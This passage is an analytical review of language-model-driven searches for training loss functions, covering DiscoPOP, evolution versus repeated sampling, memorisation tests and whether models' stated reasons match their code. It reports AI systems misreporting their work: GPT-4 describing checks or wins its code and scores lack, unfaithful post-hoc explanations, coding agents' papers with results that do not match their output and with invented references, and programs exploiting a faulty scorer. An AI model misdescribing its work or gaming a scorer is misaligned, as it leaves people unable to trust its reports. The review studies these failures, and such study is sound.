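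A graph search can combine operations in ways nobody has published, but it can only use the operations it is given. The search language used for DQNReg covers Q-learning, but *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* reports that it has trouble representing policy-gradient methods. A language model can write either kind of loss without a new search language. Its limits come from its training text, which makes them harder to see.

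A random edit in genetic programming costs almost nothing, while a proposal from a language model costs a few cents. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) got 500 to 800 proposals for $20 from ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system that uses language models. At about $3 per GPU-hour, the rate in Li's study of preference methods, one DiscoPOP training run costs $12, several hundred times as much as a proposal. A language model therefore recovers its cost if it saves even one training run in a hundred.

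### Controlled comparisons of the two kinds of edit

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared genetic programming's edits with a language model's edits on the same broken programs. One program was supposed to report whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. The researchers introduced up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor) and counted how often a single edit fixed them all. The language model had 300 million parameters and was trained on code changes from GitHub.

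The success rate of random edits fell exponentially as bugs were added, and with five bugs they failed in all 100,000 trials. This is expected if each bug needs its own lucky change. If a random edit repairs a given bug once in 20 attempts, it repairs five independent bugs once in 3.2 million. The language model could repair all five bugs, and its success rate hardly changed as the number of misnamed variables grew. It fell only when the wrong divisor added a different kind of bug. A second test with a quadratic formula gave a similar result.

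The comparison favoured the language model, which was given a comment describing what the function should do and the instruction "Fixed bugs." The random edits were also of a simple type, although Lehman and colleagues tuned their rate by hand and chose bugs that such edits could repair. More importantly, fixing a bug means restoring a known correct version, which doesn't exist when searching for a better loss. The experiment shows that a language model can make several matching changes at once, but not that it can predict which changes will improve a loss.

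*ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) compared complete searches using hand-designed tree edits with searches using Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The programs were rules for trading futures, and each search could test 1,000 of them on historical prices. Qwen3-8B rewrote a plain-English description of each rule, then translated it into code. The score was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much returns fluctuate.

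| Source of the edits | Average best score during the search | Mean score on later prices |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on examples of edits | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The same, also trained to control the size of a change | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| The same, with further preference training | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Tree edits | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The untrained model did far worse than tree edits, and ordinary training on examples didn't close the gap during the search. Only further training with a variant of DPO closed it. That training taught the model to make a small, medium or large change on request, where the size of a change is how often the new rule acts differently from its parent. The advantage during the search was statistically significant over 36 matched pairs of searches. Siper and colleagues treat the results on later prices as descriptive only.

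The paper also explains why the trained model's edits helped. Small changes to its rules usually had small effects. The rank correlation between the change in code and the change in behaviour was 0.88, compared with 0.44 for tree edits. The model's edits ruined a working rule 9% of the time, and tree edits did so 14% of the time.

The equal budget of 1,000 tests leaves out the model's training. The researchers built the training data by damaging good rules with the same tree edits, then reversing the order so that the changes led back to the good rules. This produced almost 45,000 changes, and they ran each one on market data. The trained model can be reused, but the first search with it takes much more computation once training is included. The untrained model's poor result is also weak evidence about GPT-4 and Python, because the trading rules use a special language that Qwen had probably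 hardly seen. Lehman and colleagues had expected conventional genetic programming to keep an advantage in this situation.

Neither comparison involved searching for losses. Nobody appears to have compared random edits with a language model on the same loss-search problem, giving each the same number of training runs.

### Evolving preference losses without a language model

The work of Alfano and colleagues comes closest, since they searched for preference losses, as DiscoPOP's discoverers did, but used evolution strategies. Their search space starts from the derivation of DPO. The logarithm in DPO's reward formula comes from the KL penalty. If a different penalty from a broad class replaces it, another increasing function h takes the logarithm's place, and the loss becomes

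−g( β · [h(π(y_w)) − h(π_ref(y_w)) − h(π(y_l)) + h(π_ref(y_l))] )

The loss is DPO when h = log and g = log σ. The function h comes from a mirror map. Changing only g keeps the loss in the f(βρ) family of Tang and colleagues, but changing h takes it outside that family because the loss no longer depends on ρ alone. A second version drops the reference model and adds a supervised term that trains the policy directly on the chosen answers.

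Small neural networks represent the unknown functions. Their weights can't be negative, which keeps the functions increasing whatever values the search tries. At each step, the search generates 128 random changes to the weights. It adds each change to the current weights and also subtracts it from them, which gives 256 losses. It then trains an agent with each loss and measures the agent's reward over 100 episodes.

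The agent was a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk and had to learn to walk without its fourth leg. It learned from 1,280 pairs of recorded walks. An agent trained directly on the new task scored about 3,900. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, DPO scored 1,519 and the best human-designed method 2,049, while a loss evolved on such data scored 3,417. On clean data, the same loss scored 3,931 and the best human-designed loss 3,683. These are averages over 25 agents, and the researchers tuned the human-designed losses for each dataset, so the evidence is much stronger than for DiscoPOP.

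When g was fixed at log σ, the search rediscovered known losses. It found DPO with the reference model and a variant of CPO with the supervised term. CPO is a published loss that combines supervised training with a DPO-like term.

The evolved losses did not transfer well to language models. Those that resembled CPO performed like CPO, and those with a learned g performed poorly. Alfano and colleagues suspect that the learned functions fit the robot task too closely. The functions had received only log-probabilities between −14 and −8 during the search, and their shape was irregular outside that range.

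A lesson from the experiments did transfer to a new loss, TA-MPO, which the researchers wrote by hand. It begins with supervised training and switches to SimPO's preference loss about three quarters of the way through. In a test with Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, TA-MPO won 41.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons and DPO won 32.8%. With length control, the lead shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1 (30.6% against 29.5%). With Gemma, DPO was ahead under length control on one of two datasets.

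This search used a robot task instead of a language model because it needed so many training runs. At DiscoPOP's rate of compute per loss, a single step with 256 losses would take 1,024 GPU-hours, more than twice as much as the entire DiscoPOP search. The robot task took less compute, but the losses that evolution strategies found were too specific to it. GPT-4 needed so few attempts that the researchers could test every loss directly on a language model.

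### Does evolution add anything to repeated sampling?

A language model may do well in an evolutionary search simply because it writes good programs. One can test this by asking the model for many independent programs, without showing it any parent programs or their scores, and keeping the best.

Gideoni and colleagues compared this with established systems. They also tested sampling in rounds, where the prompt contains a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. The table shows the number of problems on which each simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system.

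| Problems | Equal budget | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 optimisation heuristics | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

The competitions resemble loss search most closely, because many programs train a model before they are scored. Independent sampling did badly in the competitions, but sampling in rounds did about as well as AIDE. So seeing earlier programs seems to help, but selecting them by score may not be necessary. The evidence is limited, since the researchers had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem.

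In these experiments, the prompt and the problem formulation had larger effects than the search method. ShinkaEvolve reached the best published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, and in one of three without them. On another problem, a better mathematical formulation improved the result from 0.3521 to 0.3482 with every method (lower is better). No method had beaten 0.3521 under the old formulation.

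In another test, the programs were procedures for answering mathematics questions with a small language model, and their scores were noisy. Every search method selected a program whose accuracy fell by more than ten points on new questions, and a simple majority vote did better. Preference-loss searches have the same problem when they score each loss with a single training run.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that most comparisons give independent sampling too little compute. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and often others, so one proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. They reused the design of the earlier study by Oved and colleagues, with three evolutionary systems on five tasks, and compared these systems with 8,000 independent samples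 per task.

With equal numbers of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Good solutions to this problem keep improving under small edits.

The paper overstates the importance of tokens. In its results, evolution leads independent sampling by an average of 9% with equal numbers of proposals and 7% with equal numbers of tokens. Removing programs that exploited a faulty scorer had a much larger effect, reducing one lead from a factor of five to 2%. The comparison also stops when the independent samples run out, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs. Evolution was still improving then, so Oved and colleagues call its measured leads lower bounds.

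*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a clearer benefit for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method ran ten times, with 64 proposals per run. The evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting without scores gained little after the first few programs.

Some studies use selection without a population. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) repeatedly sample edits to the best program so far. In the DiscoPOP run, this method would have kept GPT-4 editing PADLL.

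A search can also apply random edits to what a language model has already written. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), randomly editing a model's programs solved about ten more tasks than the unedited programs did, with no further model calls. This works because checking a program against the given examples takes very little time, whereas checking a loss requires a training run.

Training a model to test a loss takes so much more compute than proposing the loss that a fair comparison should give both methods the same number of training runs, even if evolution uses six times as many tokens. Results are mixed in studies that gave both methods the same number of programs. ShinkaEvolve did worse than simple sampling with 50 programs per problem, while evolution did better with 64 in the mobile-network study.

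None of these studies searched for losses. The one relevant experiment with losses is Lu and colleagues' test on image classification, where GPT-4 did worse without scores. In its Ant search, o3-mini proposed its best drift function before receiving any feedback on its own proposals, as one would expect if sampling were enough. Xia and colleagues' best algorithm, by contrast, came from a chain of earlier variants. To test directly whether scores help with preference losses, one could run the DiscoPOP search five times with scores and five times without. At 100 losses per search, the whole test would take about 4,000 GPU-hours.

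## How much comes from what the model has already read?

GPT-4 drew on published work because Lu and colleagues instructed it to. They asked for references to earlier literature and wrote in the system prompt that GPT-4 was "deeply familiar with binary classification losses". Their paper nevertheless presents the search as a way past the limits of human creativity. Whether the search gets past those limits depends on what GPT-4 took from its reading and what it added.

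### The sources behind the printed run

GPT-4 gave a reason for each of the 18 proposals in the printed run. In at least eight of these reasons, it named a technique from another part of machine learning.

| No. | Technique GPT-4 names | Where it comes from | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Margin | Support vector machines, a type of classifier | A shift of 0.005 in the input to DPO's loss |
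| 6 | Squared hinge loss | Classification | DPO's loss, squared |
| 7 | Focal loss | Object detection in images | Less weight on pairs with a high ρ |
| 8 | Temperature scaling | Correcting a classifier's confidence | DPO with β halved |
| 9, 10 | Label smoothing | Classification | One invalid loss and one with the wrong weights |
| 14, 15 | Triplet loss | Embedding learning, which places similar items close together | Two invalid losses |

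None of these proposals beat DPO, although the focal loss and the halved β scored within noise of it. PADLL, the only proposal that did beat DPO, had no named source. Its rationale, generated by GPT-4, was that badly mismatched pairs might be outliers or errors. Giving suspected outliers less weight is an old idea in statistics, so a missing reference doesn't show that an idea is new.

GPT-4 changed some of the techniques it borrowed, not always for the better. For instance, focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. In DPO that probability is σ(βρ), but GPT-4 wrote σ(ρ). Both versions give a pair a weight of 0.25 at the start of training, when ρ = 0. At ρ = 3, the weight would still be 0.21 with σ(βρ), but it is 0.002 in GPT-4's version, so the pair contributes almost nothing to the loss.

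GPT-4's triplet loss had little in common with the standard one besides its name. A triplet loss compares an anchor with a similar item and a dissimilar one. In the revised version, GPT-4 used the policy's log-probability for the chosen answer as the anchor and the reference model's two log-probabilities as the other items. It then subtracted one "distance" from the other, which cancelled out the anchor, so the loss could not have trained the policy even if it had passed the unit tests. For example, if the reference model gives the two answers −42 and −38, the result is 4.1 whatever the policy does.

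The conversation's opening message contained only the logistic, hinge, squared and KTO losses, so DiscoPOP's exponential half also came from outside it. Tang and colleagues had listed the exponential loss as a possible preference loss in February 2024. If GPT-4's training ended before then, GPT-4 itself carried the loss over from classification. If training ended later, it may have learned it from their paper.

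### Recall, transfer, recombination and coding skill

A proposal can depend on earlier text in at least four ways:

- Recall repeats a known loss, perhaps with another constant or name. Proposal 8 is DPO with a different β. In the value-based search by Li and colleagues, several winning programs used a robust loss of the type that DQN had contained since 2015.
- Transfer takes a technique from one field and applies it in another, as with focal loss.
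- Recombination joins losses that already serve the same purpose. CELL averages two of them, and DiscoPOP mixes the same two with a weight that varies.
- Coding skill turns an idea into a function that runs and has a usable gradient.

Only the first three affect whether a loss is new. Learning PyTorch from other people's code does not mean copying their ideas, whether the learner is a researcher or GPT-4.

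GPT-4's attempt at label smoothing shows that it can recall a technique correctly and still make mistakes when coding it. Proposal 9 gave the recorded order of the answers a weight of 0.95 and the reverse order 0.10, which is a sensible version of conservative DPO that assumes about 10% of labels are wrong. It failed only because the function returned one average for the whole batch. When GPT-4 fixed this, it also changed the weights, and the loss then favoured the rejected answers.

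The weight in DiscoPOP may come partly from a similar mistake. GPT-4 used σ(ρ) there too, where σ(βρ) would have matched the rest of the formula. With σ(βρ), τ would be 1 instead of 0.05, and the loss would fall everywhere instead of rising near zero. That rise is the feature of DiscoPOP with the least obvious source in the literature. GPT-4 may have chosen σ(ρ) deliberately, but nothing in the published code suggests that the rise was intended.

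### Taking away the scores or the data

Withholding feedback from a model shows how well it does with prior knowledge alone. When Lu and colleagues withheld the scores in their image-classification test, the losses GPT-4 proposed performed worse, so the scores added something to what it already knew. But they may have helped mainly by letting GPT-4 choose which remembered idea to try next, since the two ideas it combined, label smoothing and a squared error, were both standard. The test therefore measures the value of feedback and gives little evidence about whether the ideas are new.

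Equation discovery offers more evidence, because checking a formula takes far less time than training a model. The task is to find the formula behind a table of measurements, given a description of the variables. The loop is the same as in a loss search.

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 239 problems of this type that a model should not be able to solve from memory. Of these, 111 are rearranged physics equations from Feynman's lectures. In the law of gravitation, for example, the unknown could be the distance between two bodies instead of the force. The other 128 add an invented term to a familiar equation. A chemical reaction rate might contain the usual −kA, where A is a concentration, plus a term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

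The table gives the share of problems for which GPT-4o-mini found the right formula, ignoring the values of the constants. The second row gives its results within LLM-SR, an evolutionary search that scores each formula against the data. The figures for the invented terms are averages across four sciences, weighted by the number of problems in each.

| | Rearranged equations | Equations with invented terms |
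|---|---|---|
| Description only, no data | 7.2% | about 1.5% |
| LLM-SR, with data | 31.5% | about 13.5% |

The searches scored much higher with data than without it, so they did not rely on recall alone. (The paper's peak of 28.1% for invented terms is the best result in materials science only.) However, the scores without data were low partly because the researchers had removed any rearranged equation that a language model could solve without data, and had used GPT-4o to check that the invented terms were unfamiliar. The benchmark therefore shows what a model can do when recall is blocked, not how much it normally relies on recall.

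The models were also small or old even for 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, reports that it is still hard to tell discovery from memorisation on the standard benchmarks.

### Disguising the problem

A model can recognise a famous problem from its wording. *LLM-SR* (2024), which introduced the search method in the table, tested this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Given only the description of each problem, Mixtral, an open language model, had much lower perplexity on the Feynman equations than on those in newly written problems, which suggests that it had memorised many of the Feynman equations. Unusual terms would also raise the perplexity of the new equations, so the gap does not measure memorisation alone.

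How the error falls during a search can also suggest whether a model is recalling an answer. When Shojaee and colleagues had a small Llama model propose formulas for the original Feynman problems, the error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, but this did not happen on the new problems. The sudden drop suggests that the model was recalling formulas from its training, since a real search would normally reduce the error in steps.

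*LLM-ACES* (2026) replaced the names of systems and variables in two collections of differential equations with neutral labels such as x₀ and x₁. The measurements stayed the same, so a model could still work out the equation from the data but could no longer recall it from the names. On problems with their usual names, the search recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations and 17 of 63 differential equations exactly. The paper interprets this as a sign of recall, but the search also received the error of its best formula in each of 100 rounds and could have used that feedback to reach some of the exact answers. Only comparing results on the named and relabeled versions isolates the effect of the names.

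The same test would work for preference losses. In the DiscoPOP search, the prompt included a description of the task, which was to test losses for human feedback, and input names such as "policy_chosen_logps". A disguised prompt would contain four unnamed lists of numbers and a request for a function that raises a score. Part of the experiment would need no training. One could collect 100 first proposals from each prompt and count how many in each set restate a published loss.

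A drop in quality with the names disguised would be harder to interpret. The model can also use the names to work out what the numbers mean, as could someone who has never seen DPO. A disguised search might therefore do worse because the model cannot reason about the problem, even if it had never relied on a remembered formula. The disguise could also fail, since the code for DPO's loss is short and a model might recognise it whatever names are used.

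### Banning the known answers

Sygkounas and colleagues banned several standard mechanisms, partly to find out whether fundamentally new update rules could emerge. They describe the results instead as "novel recombinations" of existing mechanisms, and attribute this to both the search space and the limits of the language model.

This admission is more credible because it weakens the case for algorithm discovery that the paper is making. It is also consistent with the two best rules, which learn a model of the environment and plan with it, a long-established approach in reinforcement learning that the ban did not cover. When a prompt bans the most obvious methods, the model can still use others it knows. Ruling out recall altogether would require banning every known method, which would take a prompt as long as a survey of the field.

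The ban may still have pushed the search towards less common combinations. Finding out would require the same search without the ban.

### Unfamiliar inputs and familiar starting points

A model that depends on the literature should struggle with quantities the literature rarely mentions. The results of Goldie and colleagues fit this. Their language model did well with gradients and running averages as inputs but failed when the inputs also included measures such as neuron dormancy.

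But the harder optimiser also had more inputs. Symbolic distillation, which fits a formula to a trained network and doesn't learn from text, also failed on it, so the number of inputs could explain part of the language model's failure. Dormancy wasn't a new concept either, since Goldie and colleagues take it from a 2023 paper. A cleaner test would keep the number of inputs fixed and change only how familiar they are.

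Goldie and colleagues report that the successful proposals stayed close to their starting points, PPO and Adam. This is as much evidence of dependence on the prompt as on the training text, because the prompt contained the starting algorithm's code. A cautious researcher given one sensible algorithm and a score to improve might also make small changes.

Separating the influence of the training text from that of the prompt would require a starting algorithm that works but is not in the literature. The training text would be the stronger influence if the proposals drifted towards PPO, and the prompt would be if they stayed near the starting algorithm.

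### Losses published after the training cutoff

A model cannot recall a paper that appeared after its training ended. One could therefore give the model only older losses and see whether it writes an equivalent of a loss published after that date. That loss should be chosen carefully, because early drafts, code and blog posts may have circulated before the paper. If the model succeeded, it could not have recalled the finished loss, but the loss might be an easy combination of older ones. Failure would mean little, because a model can find a good loss without finding that particular one.

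PADLL happens to partly match a later paper, *FocalPO*, which GPT-4 could not have read. PADLL favoured correctly ranked pairs seven months before *FocalPO* did. The formulas differ, though, and anyone who compares enough old and new losses will find a few that look alike.

When a language model writes a loss that has already been published, the match alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the loss or worked it out. Co-Reyes and colleagues' genetic programming rediscovered the standard temporal-difference loss, and Alfano and colleagues' evolution strategies rediscovered DPO, although neither search drew on published text. Some losses are good solutions that a competent search can find on its own.

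The point at which a known formula appears can help show whether the model recalled it. Its presence in the first proposal, before the model has seen any scores, suggests recall. If the model reaches the formula through a series of worse versions, the scores probably helped.

### Audits of AI-generated research ideas

Research ideas written in prose have been checked more directly for earlier sources. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 documents written by language models. Thirty-six were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, four were showcase proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system that three of the researchers who discovered DiscoPOP helped to build.

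The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of one or two earlier methods). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. For each document that scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi then wrote about it to the researchers who had produced its presumed sources.

| Score | Documents | Confirmed by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5, direct copy | 9 | 7 |
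| 4, combined borrowing | 9 | 5 |
| 3, partial overlap | 16 | – |
| 2, minor similarity | 14 | – |
| 1, original | 2 | – |

The confirmed cases make up 24% of the documents and include three of the ten papers by The AI Scientist. Adding the cases whose source authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. In six other cases, the presumed source's authors thought the overlap was smaller than the expert had, and the score fell to 3 or 2. Source authors therefore confirmed 12 of the 18 cases they checked. At the same rate, four of the six unchecked cases would be confirmed, for a total of about 32%.

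One of the showcase proposals by Si and colleagues matched a published method step by step but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". Earlier reviewers had missed the match, probably because they were judging novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source.

Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume copying, which may have raised the scores, though replies from the source papers' authors correct for some of that. A larger limitation is that the researchers did not audit human-written proposals in the same way, so nobody knows how many of those would score 4 or 5. The study shows that copying is common in proposals written by language models, but not that language models copy more than people do.

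Automatic checks would have missed much of this. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. With access to a literature search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 51% of them and GPT-4o identified 69%. Both models recognised about 89% when the original paper was placed beside the proposal, so the main difficulty is finding the source rather than seeing the similarity. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals it was given.

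Losses are easier to check against earlier work than prose, because renaming a function's variables does not change its values. A program could evaluate a candidate loss at many values of ρ and compare the curve with those of published losses, allowing for a different β and overall scale. It would identify proposal 8 as DPO. It would miss matches to earlier losses outside its collection, and losses that depend on the rest of the batch would need a more elaborate comparison.

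On the experts' scale, proposal 8 would be a clear 5 and CELL a 4. DiscoPOP falls between 4 and 3, depending on how much credit one gives its varying weight. But the charge of plagiarism doesn't apply to DiscoPOP, because Lu and colleagues name both of its component losses and cite the work they built on, whereas the documents in the audit presented borrowed methods without credit.

### Human researchers recombine too

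People also build losses from existing ideas, so if a loss made from known parts could not be a discovery, hardly any preference loss would count as one. SLiC uses the hinge loss from support vector machines of the 1990s, and IPO uses the squared loss, one of the oldest in statistics. Even DPO combines a model of choice from 1952 with an exact solution that was already known in reinforcement learning.

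This answers the objection that DiscoPOP is "only" a mixture, but it doesn't show that any given proposal is a recombination. Proposal 8, for example, is plain recall. Recombinations also aren't all equal. Rafailov and colleagues combined existing parts and derived a way to do without a separate reward model, whereas GPT-4 combined two losses and the result was judged only by its score.

The reply also weakens the claim that the search gets past the limits of human creativity. A model that builds losses from parts of human papers starts with the same ideas as human researchers. It can try more combinations than a person would have the patience for, and it may know techniques from fields that a specialist in preference training has never studied. But in the printed run, the model mostly proposed textbook classification losses, which specialists know well.

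## Can the code and the stated reasons be taken at their word?

A language model proposes a loss as a few lines of code with comments, a name and a stated reason. A person can read and check the code before any training, which nobody can do with a neural network used as an update rule. But the code may not match its description, and even an accurate description may not explain why the loss works.

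### Readable code

Goldie and colleagues rated the interpretability of their learned algorithms as bad for neural networks, medium for formulas from symbolic distillation, and good for o3-mini's code. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, not the result of a test with readers. Two drift functions from the Ant task illustrate the difference. Symbolic distillation produced

−( tanh(tanh²(log r)) + (−0.99 · log r)² ) / min( tanh(|A| · tanh(−0.19)), min(A − 0.50, r − 1, −0.53) / (|(−0.80)²| / |0.50|) )

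and this is after the researchers rounded the constants and tidied the layout. For an action with a positive advantage, o3-mini's function is

|A| · (log r − 0.2)² if log r > 0.2, and otherwise 0

It is easy to see that o3-mini's function ignores small changes and penalises larger ones. The distilled formula takes some algebra to understand. Its denominator is always negative, so the minus signs cancel, and the penalty is zero at r = 1 and positive everywhere else. It also penalises changes to actions with zero advantage. At A = 0 and r = 1.5, the penalty is about 0.74, while PPO and o3-mini's function give zero.

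Even an awkward formula is more useful than none, because readers can check it for faults. The formula distilled from the MinAtar network has a slope of about 0.57 at r = 1 when the advantage is 1, so it breaks the rule that a drift function must be flat there. The formula distilled from the OPEN optimiser on Ant moves every parameter by −0.00041 at each step and adds some noise. The gradient affects only the amount of noise, so this optimiser cannot learn.

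### Descriptions that don't match

The table compares some of GPT-4's "thoughts" from the printed DiscoPOP run, and one comment, with the scores and the code.

| Proposal | GPT-4's description | Scores or code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beat the hinge loss and IPO | Scored 7.709; hinge scored 7.881 and IPO 7.840 |
| 3 | Slightly beat DPO | Scored 7.738; DPO scored 7.888 |
| 7 | More weight where the policy differs from the reference | Almost no weight if the difference favours the chosen answer |
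| 11 | More weight on recent decisions | Weight depends on a pair's place in the batch |
| 12 | Less weight on heavily mismatched pairs | Half the weight on any pair with a negative ρ |
| 15 | Added checks against missing values | No checks |
| 16 | Keeps one loss per pair | Averages all pairs into one number |

For proposal 11, GPT-4 wrote that the loss should emphasise the policy's recent decisions because they might better reflect its current state. But the answers come from a fixed dataset, so the policy made none of these decisions. With two pairs per processor, the code gives one pair a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 1, then scales both down equally. The result is practically DPO, and its fitness of 7.872 is close to DPO's. GPT-4 still concluded that emphasising recent samples can help.

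GPT-4 then built PADLL, the best loss of the run, on that conclusion. The factor of 0.9 in PADLL is left over from the decay rate in proposal 11 and has almost no effect because it applies to every pair. The important part is the halved weight for misranked pairs, which has nothing to do with recency. The program scores only the code, so a false inference can lead to a good loss, and nothing in the loop corrects a false explanation. After proposal 10 failed, GPT-4 attributed the failure to label smoothing itself instead of the faulty weights in its proposal, and never returned to the idea.

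The code can also have an important effect that the description leaves out. Proposal 2 subtracts a margin from ρ that is supposed to adapt to the policy's confidence. Let d be the policy's log-probability for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one, and d_ref the same difference for the reference model, so that ρ = d − d_ref. The code subtracts |d| − |d_ref|, which leaves

(d − |d|) − (d_ref − |d_ref|)

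If the policy ranks the pair correctly, even narrowly, d is positive and the first bracket is zero. The result then no longer depends on the policy, so the pair contributes no gradient. This may be why the loss scored only 7.519, but GPT-4's tentative explanation was too much variability or too harsh a penalty.

Names can be just as misleading. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data falls, such as the median. AQL's "moving quantile" is

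0.5 + 0.01 · (σ(mean of ρ) − 0.5)

which lies between 0.495 and 0.505 whatever the data are. The code computes it afresh for each batch and stores nothing, so it cannot track anything during training. DBAQL computes the same number and then ignores it. The format of GPT-4's replies may have contributed to these errors. The thought and the name come before the code, so the name describes a plan rather than a finished function.

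The comments in o3-mini's two best drift functions are accurate, including one that describes the MinAtar penalty as behaving like x⁴/8 near x = 0. However, another comment in the MinAtar function describes the last step as preventing negative values but omits that it also removes the penalty for every action with a negative advantage.

Some comments can't be checked from the function alone. In an optimiser, o3-mini labels the running average m_0.999 "very long-term momentum". This is right under the usual convention, in which 0.999 is the weight of past gradients. But the prompt defines 0.999 as the weight of the newest gradient, so the average would keep almost nothing of earlier ones. Checking which definition is correct requires the program that computes the averages.

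People also make mistakes when they describe code. Lu and colleagues' list of discovered losses gives the exponential part of DiscoPOP as e^(βρ), which would make the loss grow as the policy improves. GPT-4's code correctly uses e^(−βρ). When a formula and the code disagree, the published scores are for the loss as coded.

### Five losses that misuse β

Five of the seven losses in the catalogue use β incorrectly. According to Lu and colleagues, a loss should multiply ρ by β before doing anything else with it. Otherwise, a user who changes β to hold the policy closer to the reference model also changes the shape of the loss. β is missing from the weight in DiscoPOP, the variance in DBAQL, the "quantile" in AQL, the distance in AQFL, and all of PFL.

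DBAQL can go wrong when a user raises β, because the loss can change from almost pure DPO to a nearly even mixture of DPO and the exponential loss. At β = 0.05, if two pairs' values of ρ differ by 3, the logistic (DPO) part gets 99% of the weight. At β = 0.5, the policy should stay about ten times closer to the reference model, so the difference might shrink to 0.3 and the logistic part's weight to 51%.

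Lu and colleagues corrected all five formulas by hand. The original fitness scores apply to the corrected formulas only at β = 0.05, where the formulas are equivalent to GPT-4's code.

The search could not have revealed these errors because β was 0.05 in every run. The prompt also did little to steer GPT-4 away from them. It gives the value of β but doesn't explain its purpose, and one of the four example losses, IPO, uses ρ without first multiplying it by β. (This is harmless in IPO, which can be rewritten in terms of βρ.) Lu and colleagues suggest requiring losses in future searches to multiply ρ by β.

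### Do the stated reasons explain anything?

A stated reason may not be what led the model to write the code, and it may not be why the loss works.

In Lu and colleagues' image-classification pilot, the search did about as well when the prompt left out GPT-4's earlier thoughts, so the code and scores were apparently enough for GPT-4 to continue the search. This result doesn't show whether writing a new thought before each loss helps, or whether the thoughts are true.

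Researchers call an explanation unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models sometimes justify their answers after the fact. Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed this for deployed models in 2025. Unfaithful explanations are a less serious problem for loss functions, because people can test the code without trusting the explanation. Similarly, *VERITAS* (2026), a system that tests scientific hypotheses on image data, bases its conclusions on plans, code and statistical results that others can inspect and rerun, rather than on its agents' descriptions of them.

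Research on coding agents gives some evidence of how often descriptions and code disagree. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with written descriptions. They classified 1.7% of the descriptions as clearly inconsistent with the code, with rates from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Annotators also sorted 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong by type of fault. The most common fault, at 45%, was claiming a change that the code did not contain. GPT-4's description of proposal 15 has this fault, because it lists checks that are missing from the code.

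The low overall rate is only partly reassuring. Gong and colleagues' automatic measure uses the length of the description, the types of file it mentions and the type of task. It missed 45% of the clear mismatches that annotators had found, and about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false alarms. It also can't distinguish a weight that depends on recency from one that depends on position in the batch. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally fit their code, but it measured similarity of wording and meaning, and a description of proposal 11 that confused recency with batch position would still be very similar to the code by that measure.

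Mismatches were much more common when agents ran whole research projects. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents each write 39 computer science papers, then compared the papers with the agents' code and output.

| Agent | Papers whose results don't match the output | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% |
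| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% |

An automatic reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as typical human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewing agents that could also see the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower. The two kinds of review also used different systems and instructions, so access to the code may not explain the whole difference.

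None of these studies examined loss functions, and the agents differed so much that applying any one rate to a new proposer is risky. The studies do suggest that newer models still need checking. In Xia and colleagues' 2026 search, for instance, Gemini 3 Pro presented an "analytic" standard deviation as a new idea, although it equals the ordinary one.

### How to check a proposed loss

Most errors of this kind are easy to find with a few tests on made-up numbers, which take minutes and need no training.

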